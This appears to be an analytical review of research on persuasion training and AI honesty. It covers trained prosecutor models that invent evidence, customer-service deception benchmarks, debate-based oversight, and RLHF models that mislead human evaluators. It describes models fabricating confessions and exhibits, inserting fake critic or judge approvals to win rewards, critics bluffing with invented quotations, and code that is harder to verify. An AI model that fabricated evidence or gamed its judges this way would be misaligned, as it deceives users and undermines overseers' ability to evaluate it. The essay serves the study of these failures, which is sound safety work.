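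In games against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, with the largest increases in fabrication, misrepresentation and what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. At least one fabrication appeared in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. We would expect this difference if a demanding receiver makes fabrication more worthwhile.

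In one case, two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor, and a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room. After the first speech by the trained 4B model, which acted as prosecutor, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and explained that it had heard neither an eyewitness to the theft nor a confession. In its second speech, the model invented evidence to fill these gaps. It cited a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and described a surveillance video, timed to the minute, although the case comes from a collection of trials that ends in 1913.

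In a forgery case, the trained 8B model had already raised the juror's belief to 0.92 by the final round. It still added three exhibits, numbered as if they came from the record: a forensic examiner's testimony, bank records and a recorded confession. Standard GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group, so small differences between highly successful speeches can still produce full-sized training signals. The pressure to add exhibits therefore may not weaken as the juror approaches certainty.

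The rise in belief coercion is weaker evidence of misconduct than an invented confession is. The definition covers any speech that states a specific probability of guilt or tells the juror what verdict to reach. Real prosecutors ask for convictions, and the prompt in this game repeatedly mentions probabilities and Bayesian updating, so a prosecutor who puts the probability of guilt at over 90% may just be using the prompt's language.

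After their courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two settings in which they had not trained, and the 8B model's count of fabrications more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using facts about features such as a garage or a quiet location. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The increase suggests that training changed something more general than courtroom phrasing, although the 28 nutrition games all draw on the same five claims. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern in the courtroom.

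### Honest strategies also pay

A rise in fabrication during training does not prove that fabrication earned the reward. To see which strategies accompany large belief shifts, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. The games covered the 100 test cases, both prosecutor models, and prompts ranging from the ordinary one to instructions to use a single named strategy.

A raw comparison would mislead, because some cases have stronger evidence than others and some combinations of prompt and model are more persuasive whatever the strategy. The researchers therefore removed both effects:

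adjusted belief = final belief − effect of prompt and model − effect of case

Suppose the juror's belief usually ends at 0.8 in a case where the police caught the defendant with the stolen goods, and at 0.4 in a case that rests on one doubtful witness. If we ignore the prompt and model, a game that ends at 0.85 in the strong case counts as +0.05, and a game that ends at 0.6 in the weak case counts as +0.2. The researchers also recorded whether each strategy appeared in a game (1 or 0), adjusted those values in the same way, and correlated them with the adjusted beliefs. A positive correlation means that games with the strategy tended to end in higher belief than one would expect from the case, prompt and model.

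Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the highest correlations of all 42 strategies, and they were also the misaligned strategies that training increased most. But logical appeal and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the receiver's judgement) also had positive correlations, so the game rewarded honest as well as dishonest argument. Wei and colleagues conclude that, under this reward, training can favour whichever effective behaviour is easiest to discover.

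There are reasons to think fabrication was an easy strategy to discover, although the correlations do not measure this. The untrained models already invented about one claim per game, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce from the start. An argument can also combine honest and dishonest strategies. For example, careful reasoning from an invented confession counts as a logical appeal.

These are only correlations. The prosecutor reads the juror's stated belief between speeches and may demand a verdict more boldly when the juror is nearly convinced. High belief would then be a cause of the coercive language as well as an effect of it. A stronger test would add or remove one fabricated claim and leave the rest of the speech unchanged.

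Writers trained against other receivers have learned better habits. Han and colleagues trained writers against a receiver that initially opposed the claim, and the writers learned to make concessions and answer objections in advance. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* held the simulated receiver to principled behaviour, and the writer learned to work out the receiver's position before acting on it. A writer could use all these methods and still invent facts, but these results suggest that the receiver's behaviour strongly influences which methods training reinforces.

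### Whether the writer recognises its own inventions

Calling a fabrication a lie implies that the writer knows it is made up. Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, where the model recognises that a claim has no support but makes it anyway, from hallucination, where the model mistakes its own invention for part of the record.

To tell them apart, they collected fabricated claims from each prosecutor before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps, with 100 claims from each stage. They then asked the model from each of the three stages whether each claim was true. The direct version of the question gave the model the case and the evidence list, outside any argument. The in-role version replayed the trial up to the speech containing the fabrication, when the court interrupted and required a truthful answer for the record.

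Their printed example comes from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where rumours of a ghost had alarmed residents for weeks. The claim to assess was that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. The example is awkward because the auditor is instructed not to count statements about what did not happen as fabrications.

In both models, claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than claims invented early. But when given the same claims, each model accepted more of them as true after more training. Both models also made more mistakes in role than when asked directly.

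Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrication is partly hallucination and partly deception. If so, developers cannot rely on questioning a model to find its fabrications, because the training that produces them also makes its answers less reliable. Wei and colleagues later found that teaching models to detect fabrications did little to stop them from using misaligned strategies.

This test has two weaknesses. All the claims in it were false, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" would look the same as one that could no longer tell what the evidence showed. The in-role question is also ambiguous. A model trained to secure convictions might lie to the court to protect its case, and the test would count that lie as a failure to recognize that the claim was false.

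The model's written reasoning before each speech also leaves it unclear whether the model was knowingly lying. In the Gutteridge case, the model noted what the prosecution still lacked, then wrote that it would "now reveal" evidence to fill the gap. In the forgery case, it listed kinds of proof that would remove the remaining doubt, then presented them as exhibits in the speech. It did not say in either case that it was inventing evidence. It went from describing evidence that would help to treating that evidence as real, without acknowledging the difference, which doesn't fit a knowing lie or an innocent mistake very well.

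### How far the courtroom result reaches

The same language model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted fabrications. The prosecutors in the basic game had no incentive to fool the auditor, because its findings did not affect their reward. A more likely source of error is that the model overlooks the same kinds of fabrication in both roles, even though the auditor has the evidence list. The reported counts would then be too low.

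Doctoral students in computer science checked the auditor's verdicts on all 11 misaligned strategies, but for only 30 games. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But the students saw the auditor's verdicts before making their own judgments, which tends to inflate agreement. The 30 games came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. None came from the prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, whose fabrications are the main finding.

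The simulated juror is a larger limitation. It accepted the prosecutor's evidence as true because it was prompted to, and there was no defence lawyer to object. A human juror would probably have questioned a surveillance video in a Victorian or Edwardian trial. The findings therefore apply best to people who cannot check claims or have been told they don't need to. Many readers of opinion articles and fundraising letters are in roughly that position, but the effect on a simulated juror is not a reliable estimate of the effect on them.

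### A contrary result from customer service

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports an experiment in which training did not clearly increase lying. Its test, KnownLieBench, has a language model play a customer-service agent whose employer would profit from denying a customer something they are owed, such as a refund to their card. The agent receives a private note about the company's interests but no instruction to lie. The customer, another language model, can look up the company's policy.

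Before each conversation, the researchers ask the agent a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and they score the conversation for deception only if the agent answers correctly. This check largely rules out ignorance as the reason when the agent later denies the entitlement. The courtroom experiment has no such check. The deception rate is the share of scored conversations in which the agent makes a false claim, weighting eight areas of business equally, including airline refunds, health insurance and debt collection.

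The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations in several ways. One reward depended on whether the agent's final action gave the company or the customer the preferred outcome. Another used a judge model's verdict on whether the agent had lied. The table shows the main results on cases not used in training. "Imitation" means training the model to copy its highest-scoring conversations.

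| What training rewarded | Method | Deception rate before | After | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | Imitation | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| Company's preferred outcome | DPO | 51% | 50% | −8 to +8 |
| Company's preferred outcome | GRPO | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 |
| Lying | Imitation | 47% | 52% | −4 to +13 |
| Lying | DPO | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |
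| Customer's owed outcome | Imitation | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |

Training that favoured the company had no clear effect on how often the agent lied. Training it to imitate conversations that gave customers what they were owed reduced lying by 11 points, the only clear change. The lying rate of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, moved in the expected directions, rising from 21% to between 23% and 25% after training that favoured the company, but that test was too small to be conclusive.

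A company-favouring reward would be expected to teach deception here if every persuasion reward quickly did so, but it differs from a belief-shift reward because the agent itself carries out the final action. The agent can issue store credit instead of a card refund without convincing the customer of anything, so it may not need to lie. A lie may also fail, because the customer can check the policy. In the courtroom game, the prosecutor earns almost nothing unless the juror's belief moves, and the juror has nothing to check the prosecutor's claims against.

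The training was also fairly weak. The researchers used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and ran GRPO for 50 steps. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended in the company's preferred outcome, while 49% ended in the customer's favour, so there were few successes to learn from. Even the reward that directly encouraged lying did not produce a clear increase in it, so the experiment probably could not have detected a moderate incentive to deceive. The researchers warn against concluding that other kinds of training would have no effect.

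The model's lies did succeed more often after it learned to imitate conversations that the judge had marked as containing a lie. In conversations without any company incentive, their success rate rose from 41% to 77%. In most of the eight areas, success meant that the customer did not catch the lie and did not receive what they were owed. Imitating conversations marked as honest raised the rate almost as much, to 76%, so the reward for lying cannot explain the increase. Both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals for the change that run from about 11 points to more than 60. Auditors still have reason to measure how often lies succeed separately from how many the model tells.

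The starting model may matter as much as the reward. Without extra training, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lied in fewer than 2% of scored KnownLieBench conversations when they had the company's private note, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Reward training amplifies what a model already does, so a model that almost never invents evidence should learn to do so more slowly than the Qwen prosecutors, which began at about one invention per game. However, a model that starts out honest may not stay that way. When Wei and colleagues first trained their prosecutors on speeches free of misaligned strategies, the prosecutors quickly returned to those strategies once belief shift became the reward.

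## The case that an opponent keeps a persuasive model honest

The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment faced no defence lawyer, so nobody objected when they invented a confession. Some researchers think a second model, rewarded for exposing the writer's errors, could solve this problem. A false claim could then lose the writer more reward than it gains, so developers could reward persuasion without rewarding dishonesty. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of training as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their human judges.

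### The debate game

Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The case for this setup depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is true, each model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess this reply, but not everything else relevant to the choice. A model with a better objection would have raised it, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they didn't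 pursue.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a short proof, which is enough for the class of problems called NP. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger, if two perfect debaters argue in front of it.

Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose a model claims that there are 78,500 primes below 1,000,000, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them all, but the opponent can demand a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The model then has to split that half, and after about 20 splits only one number is left. The model loses when the judge checks whether that number is prime and finds the model's count wrong. The judge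 only has to add pairs of counts and test one number.

The case rests on further assumptions when real models argue before human judges. Training has to find something close to the best strategies and stay there. The judge has to be good enough, but people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The evidence debaters reveal has to be genuine, because a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. One exposed flaw should also be enough to defeat an argument, an assumption that suits proofs better than cases that combine many weak pieces of evidence.

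Irving and colleagues also want both models to be free to choose their answers, and even to choose the same one. Neither model then has to defend a falsehood, unlike in a court or a debating society, where someone may have to.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing six pixels in total to a judge, a neural network that could not see the rest of the image. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept such results for images and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) likewise asked whether truth has an advantage where statements are hard to fact-check.

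### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether persuasive debaters help or mislead a judge. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

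| Help available | Language-model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-k selection, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments most likely to persuade a judge. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate.

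The explanation involves Elo ratings, a measure of skill best known from chess. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the first rating is G points higher than the second, then in a debate between two copies of the same model, the copy with the correct answer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

A debater with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of debates, and one with a 200-point advantage wins 76%. More persuasive debaters had a larger G. Among consultants, selection helped those arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

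The verified quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went beyond selection and used DPO to train debaters against copies of themselves, on questions from the same collection. This training made judges significantly more accurate, which earlier attempts at training debaters had not done.

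Both experiments measured whether the judge found the right answer. They could not measure whether the reward makes a writer more truthful, because the researchers assigned debaters the answers to defend, some of which were wrong.

### Training a writer and a critic together

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which the writer chose its own answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a writer solve competition-style mathematics problems while a critic argued that its solutions were wrong. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge and supplies the reward.)

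A single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the writer and the critic, with different instructions for each role, and was trained in both at once. It could reason privately before writing, but the judge and the other role saw only the finished text. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own, slightly more than the writer could at the start, but the writer soon overtook it.

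For each exchange, the judge voted eight times on whether the writer's final answer was correct. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes for the writer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

They also measured how well the judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

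MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.63. If the writer learns to impress the judge, so that it accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.25. The writer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, although it solves no more problems.

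When the writer trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The writer's accuracy peaked and then declined, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The writer also started adding comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions had such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing whatever remains. The writer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. It overlooked that the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it at any point in the afternoon, which makes the answer 704. The judge accepted the writer's solution,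 which included approving remarks from a critic that did not exist in this version of the game and assurances that the judge would find the logic clear.

When training included a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the writer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. On problems not used in training, peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)).

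A gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if further training does little to reduce it. But some of this stability may come from gentler training, since the runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the writer to solve problems.

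Other changes to the training helped less. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the writer was no better than using no critic. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions, the kind of comparison behind many persuasion rewards, led the writer to exploit the judge faster.

Training with the reward also overrode the prompt when the researchers instructed the writer to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. The writer complied at first, but training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened with and without a critic, probably because the writer could convince the judge more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate error.

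### Critics that bluff

The critic itself did not become honest. Its usual instructions described it as an "honest broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything, since it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the writer. Some of its objections were sound. In one case, it explained in a few sentences why the variables could never reach the value at which the writer had calculated a minimum. Other objections were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

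The experiment worked only when the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, add that the writer's accuracy collapsed. A writer that loses every debate gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

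The critic had two advantages. The judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic could tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the writer had to prepare for any attack. The word limit reduced the critic's dominance, but it may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Bluffing was worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the writer's solution or falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem. Letting the writer reply made the judge more reliable and the writer almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge. But the replies also contained words in all capitals and accusations against the critic.

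Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They intend to keep only the writer's first response after training. This is reasonable if the dishonesty stays in the critic's role. But the writer and the critic share weights, and Kenton and colleagues leave to future work how debate training affects deception more generally. In the courtroom experiment, the models also fabricated more outside the role they had trained in.

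Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both writer and critic. The writer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve of the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, after the writer's last chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the model, which led the experimenters to limit its reasoning artificially. Even so, in both experiments the writer improved while its critic became less honest.

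Because of problems like these, training may not find the honest strategies that theory recommends. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied a variant of debate in which one model argues and another estimates whether its claims are true. Trained agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

A critic's usefulness also depends on what it can see that the judge can't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training them. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

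Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In those cases, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, so training would reward the writer less often for misleading the judge.

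Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their findings with added mathematics as *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. In both versions, adding a critic to a weak judge is not enough by itself.

### From mathematics to contested arguments

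A mathematics problem of this kind has one correct answer, and a judge can often check an alleged error line by line. Kenton and colleagues expect that in subjective domains a judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that is flattering or merely plausible. They also told their judge to consider only the final answer, so a writer could earn full marks for a correct answer with faulty reasoning. In a political argument, the writer's task is to produce the reasoning, and there may be no final answer to check.

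Another important difference is that the writer in the mathematics game can choose its answer. If the critic attacks that answer, the writer can do better next time by giving the right one. A campaign that wants the best possible case against a minimum wage has already chosen the answer. If the evidence for that side is weak, the writer can't switch sides to avoid criticism, and it may still be rewarded for inventing evidence if the critic misses it or the judge doesn't believe the critic.

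*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that sincerity makes models more persuasive even on questions without agreed answers. The researchers asked four language models for their positions on moral dilemmas and opinion questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model held the same position after rewording. The models then debated each other, with a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when defending the position they had originally given.

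This advantage could come from the judge agreeing with the debater's position and not from the debater's sincerity. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge favoured the same side of a given question about 85% of the time on average, across different pairs of debaters and both assignments of sides. Language models probably share many moral views, so a debater that argued for its own position was often arguing for the judge's too.

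Which arguments did better also depended on how the experimenters measured persuasion. GPT-5, which was not told the model's position, compared individual arguments by the same model and rated those that contradicted its position as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding debate wins might therefore favour sincere arguments, while rewarding argument quality favours insincere ones.

Models that could choose their side did not always argue sincerely either. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with a model's position, the model often chose to defend the opposite one. These models often chose the side they expected the judge to favor, whereas Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters who could choose their answers would choose true ones.

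Debate can be useful even when people already hold views on the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19 and climate change claims, using human judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. They conclude that debate is a promising way to supervise AI on contested topics. These claims are controversial but factual, so evidence can count against them. Even when evidence helps to establish how many infections a lockdown prevented, it cannot settle how much freedom people should give up to prevent them.

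An opponent is most likely to keep a writer honest about the factual parts of a contested argument. If the writer cites a nonexistent study in its case against the death penalty, the opponent can point this out, and a judge with access to the literature can confirm it. A judge without that access has only the opponent's word, and an opponent trained to win will make the same accusation against a real study if the judge is likely to believe it.

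## Whether human-feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing

A judge who can't look anything up has to go by how an argument reads, so training a model to satisfy such judges could make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known test of this with human readers in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The same year, three other researchers re-ran part of the training and argued that faults in the setup had produced much of the reported effect.

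### The experiment

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was correct, and the other option was the wrong answer with the most votes. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

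The researchers first trained both 7-billion-parameter writer models to imitate examples, then used PPO to train them to score well on a stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

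A program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with evaluators' verdicts.

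Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped applicants who performed badly in a trial round, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than average.

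| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed.

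Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, reports a 1.8-point drop with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

A rough calculation suggests that evaluators approved correct answers less often after the model was trained on the task-specific reward. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself raise approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

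Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. Lack of effort doesn't explain them either. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

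Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had people evaluate 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the stand-in rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure", as one would expect when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. This comparison links the increase in misleading output to the choice of reward, since PPO alone did not produce it.

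### How the arguments changed

The reading model already made up evidence before PPO, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After PPO, evaluators found its made-up evidence more convincing.

In one case, the trained model wrongly answered that redirecting funds to open-access journals would give publishers more money. It supported this answer with supposed quotations about how many billions open access would add to national economies. Wen and colleagues class this support as fabricated. Even if the figures were genuine, a gain to a national economy, such as Britain's, would not show that publishers gained. The evaluator nevertheless agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

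Training also made the model better at choosing genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, the rulers, called the Belphins, are robots. The untrained model argued that they were aliens and quoted an irrelevant line. The trained model also argued this but quoted lines about coming from beyond the stars, and an evaluator concluded that it had supplied the necessary evidence. Checking the quotations against the story would not have caught the problem, because they were real but selectively chosen.

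Other changes made errors harder to notice. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but the trained model defended one answer throughout. It also made subtle errors about cause and effect instead of obvious ones. These habits don't depend on a particular story, so a model could use them on any question.

Training also made the model's incorrect programs harder to catch. They often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught only the untrained model's error. The trained model divided its code into fewer functions and used more complicated branching, which made the logic harder to follow and left evaluators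 relying on their own simple tests.

### The missing stories

The critics had planned to build on this experiment. While reproducing it, they noticed that their trained models each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's released pre-PPO model also chose B in 88.5% of cases. When the critics read the code, they found two problems with the reading task.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the writer's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The appendix of the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the effect of leaving out the story. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment hadn't read the stories either, but they had a tool that marked genuine quotations.

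The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the writer. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened texts, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the writer could only guess an answer and make the guess sound well supported.

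Training changes the odds that a model writes one text rather than another only if the two receive different rewards. A judge that cannot see the evidence gives a right answer and an equally plausible wrong one the same reward, so training does not change the odds between them. It does make the model more likely to write the better-sounding versions of both answers.

The critics then repaired the setup, using only the general reward. They gave the writer and the reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the writer reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, reaching about 70% during training, compared with roughly 50% in the original setup, the rate expected from guessing.

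They also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories and a reward model without access to the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The critics report no reward hacking even in this setup, and suggest that the original result depended on an older model or on particular prompts.

That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. The critics counted only cases where reward rose and accuracy fell, but a writer model that is already guessing between two answers has little accuracy to lose. If its reward rises while it keeps guessing, its arguments have improved only according to the judge, which is also reward hacking. The critics did not run a human study, so they could not show whether arguments for wrong answers had become more convincing to people.

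The comparison with full stories also changed several things at once. The new prompts described a checker that marked quotations matching the story, which alone would discourage invention. The critics had a small computing budget, with each run taking eight high-end processors about three days, and they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. They also did not repair or retrain the version with the task-specific reward. They did show that, with the same model and prompts, giving both sides the story raised accuracy from near chance to about 70%.

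These objections apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

### The reply

The original team replied that they had deliberately made the rewards flawed to simulate supervision by people who lack the time to check a long text. They stood by their description of the misleading behaviour as unintended because they had not told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They also pointed out that common training software shortens long inputs, and that developers with small budgets may do the same.

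The comparison with hurried readers is partly convincing, because three minutes at a normal reading speed is enough for only about a fifth of one of these stories. But a hurried reader can still search the text for a quotation or read the passage that seems most relevant, which a reward model without the text can't do. The reply also doesn't justify hiding the story from the writer. Hurried supervision is a weakness of the judge, so a model that answers questions about a story should still be able to read it.

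The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about a model that lacks support for its claims and trains against a judge who cannot tell whether they are supported. That model learned to mislead people, even though they had the source in front of them and were paid to get the answer right. The experiment provides little evidence about models that can find the right answer and train against judges who can check it.

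Readers of arguments are often worse off than these evaluators, because they rarely have the sources and because writers may have to defend a position they have little evidence for. The critics reasonably regard such conditions as faults in a question-answering experiment, but the same conditions are fairly normal in persuasion.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation with models trained on full stories. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a related human study that involved no persuasion training, found no sign that AI assistants were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. It also found that an assistant was more persuasive if it had been helpful earlier. If readers don't find arguments for true answers more persuasive, a reward based on their reactions will not favour those arguments.

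### Judges that could check but don't

Later researchers have mostly used language models as judges to study this problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it on those verdicts with DPO. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate stayed in line with it.

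The gap between how often the judge accepts an answer and how often the answer is correct follows from two error rates:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate

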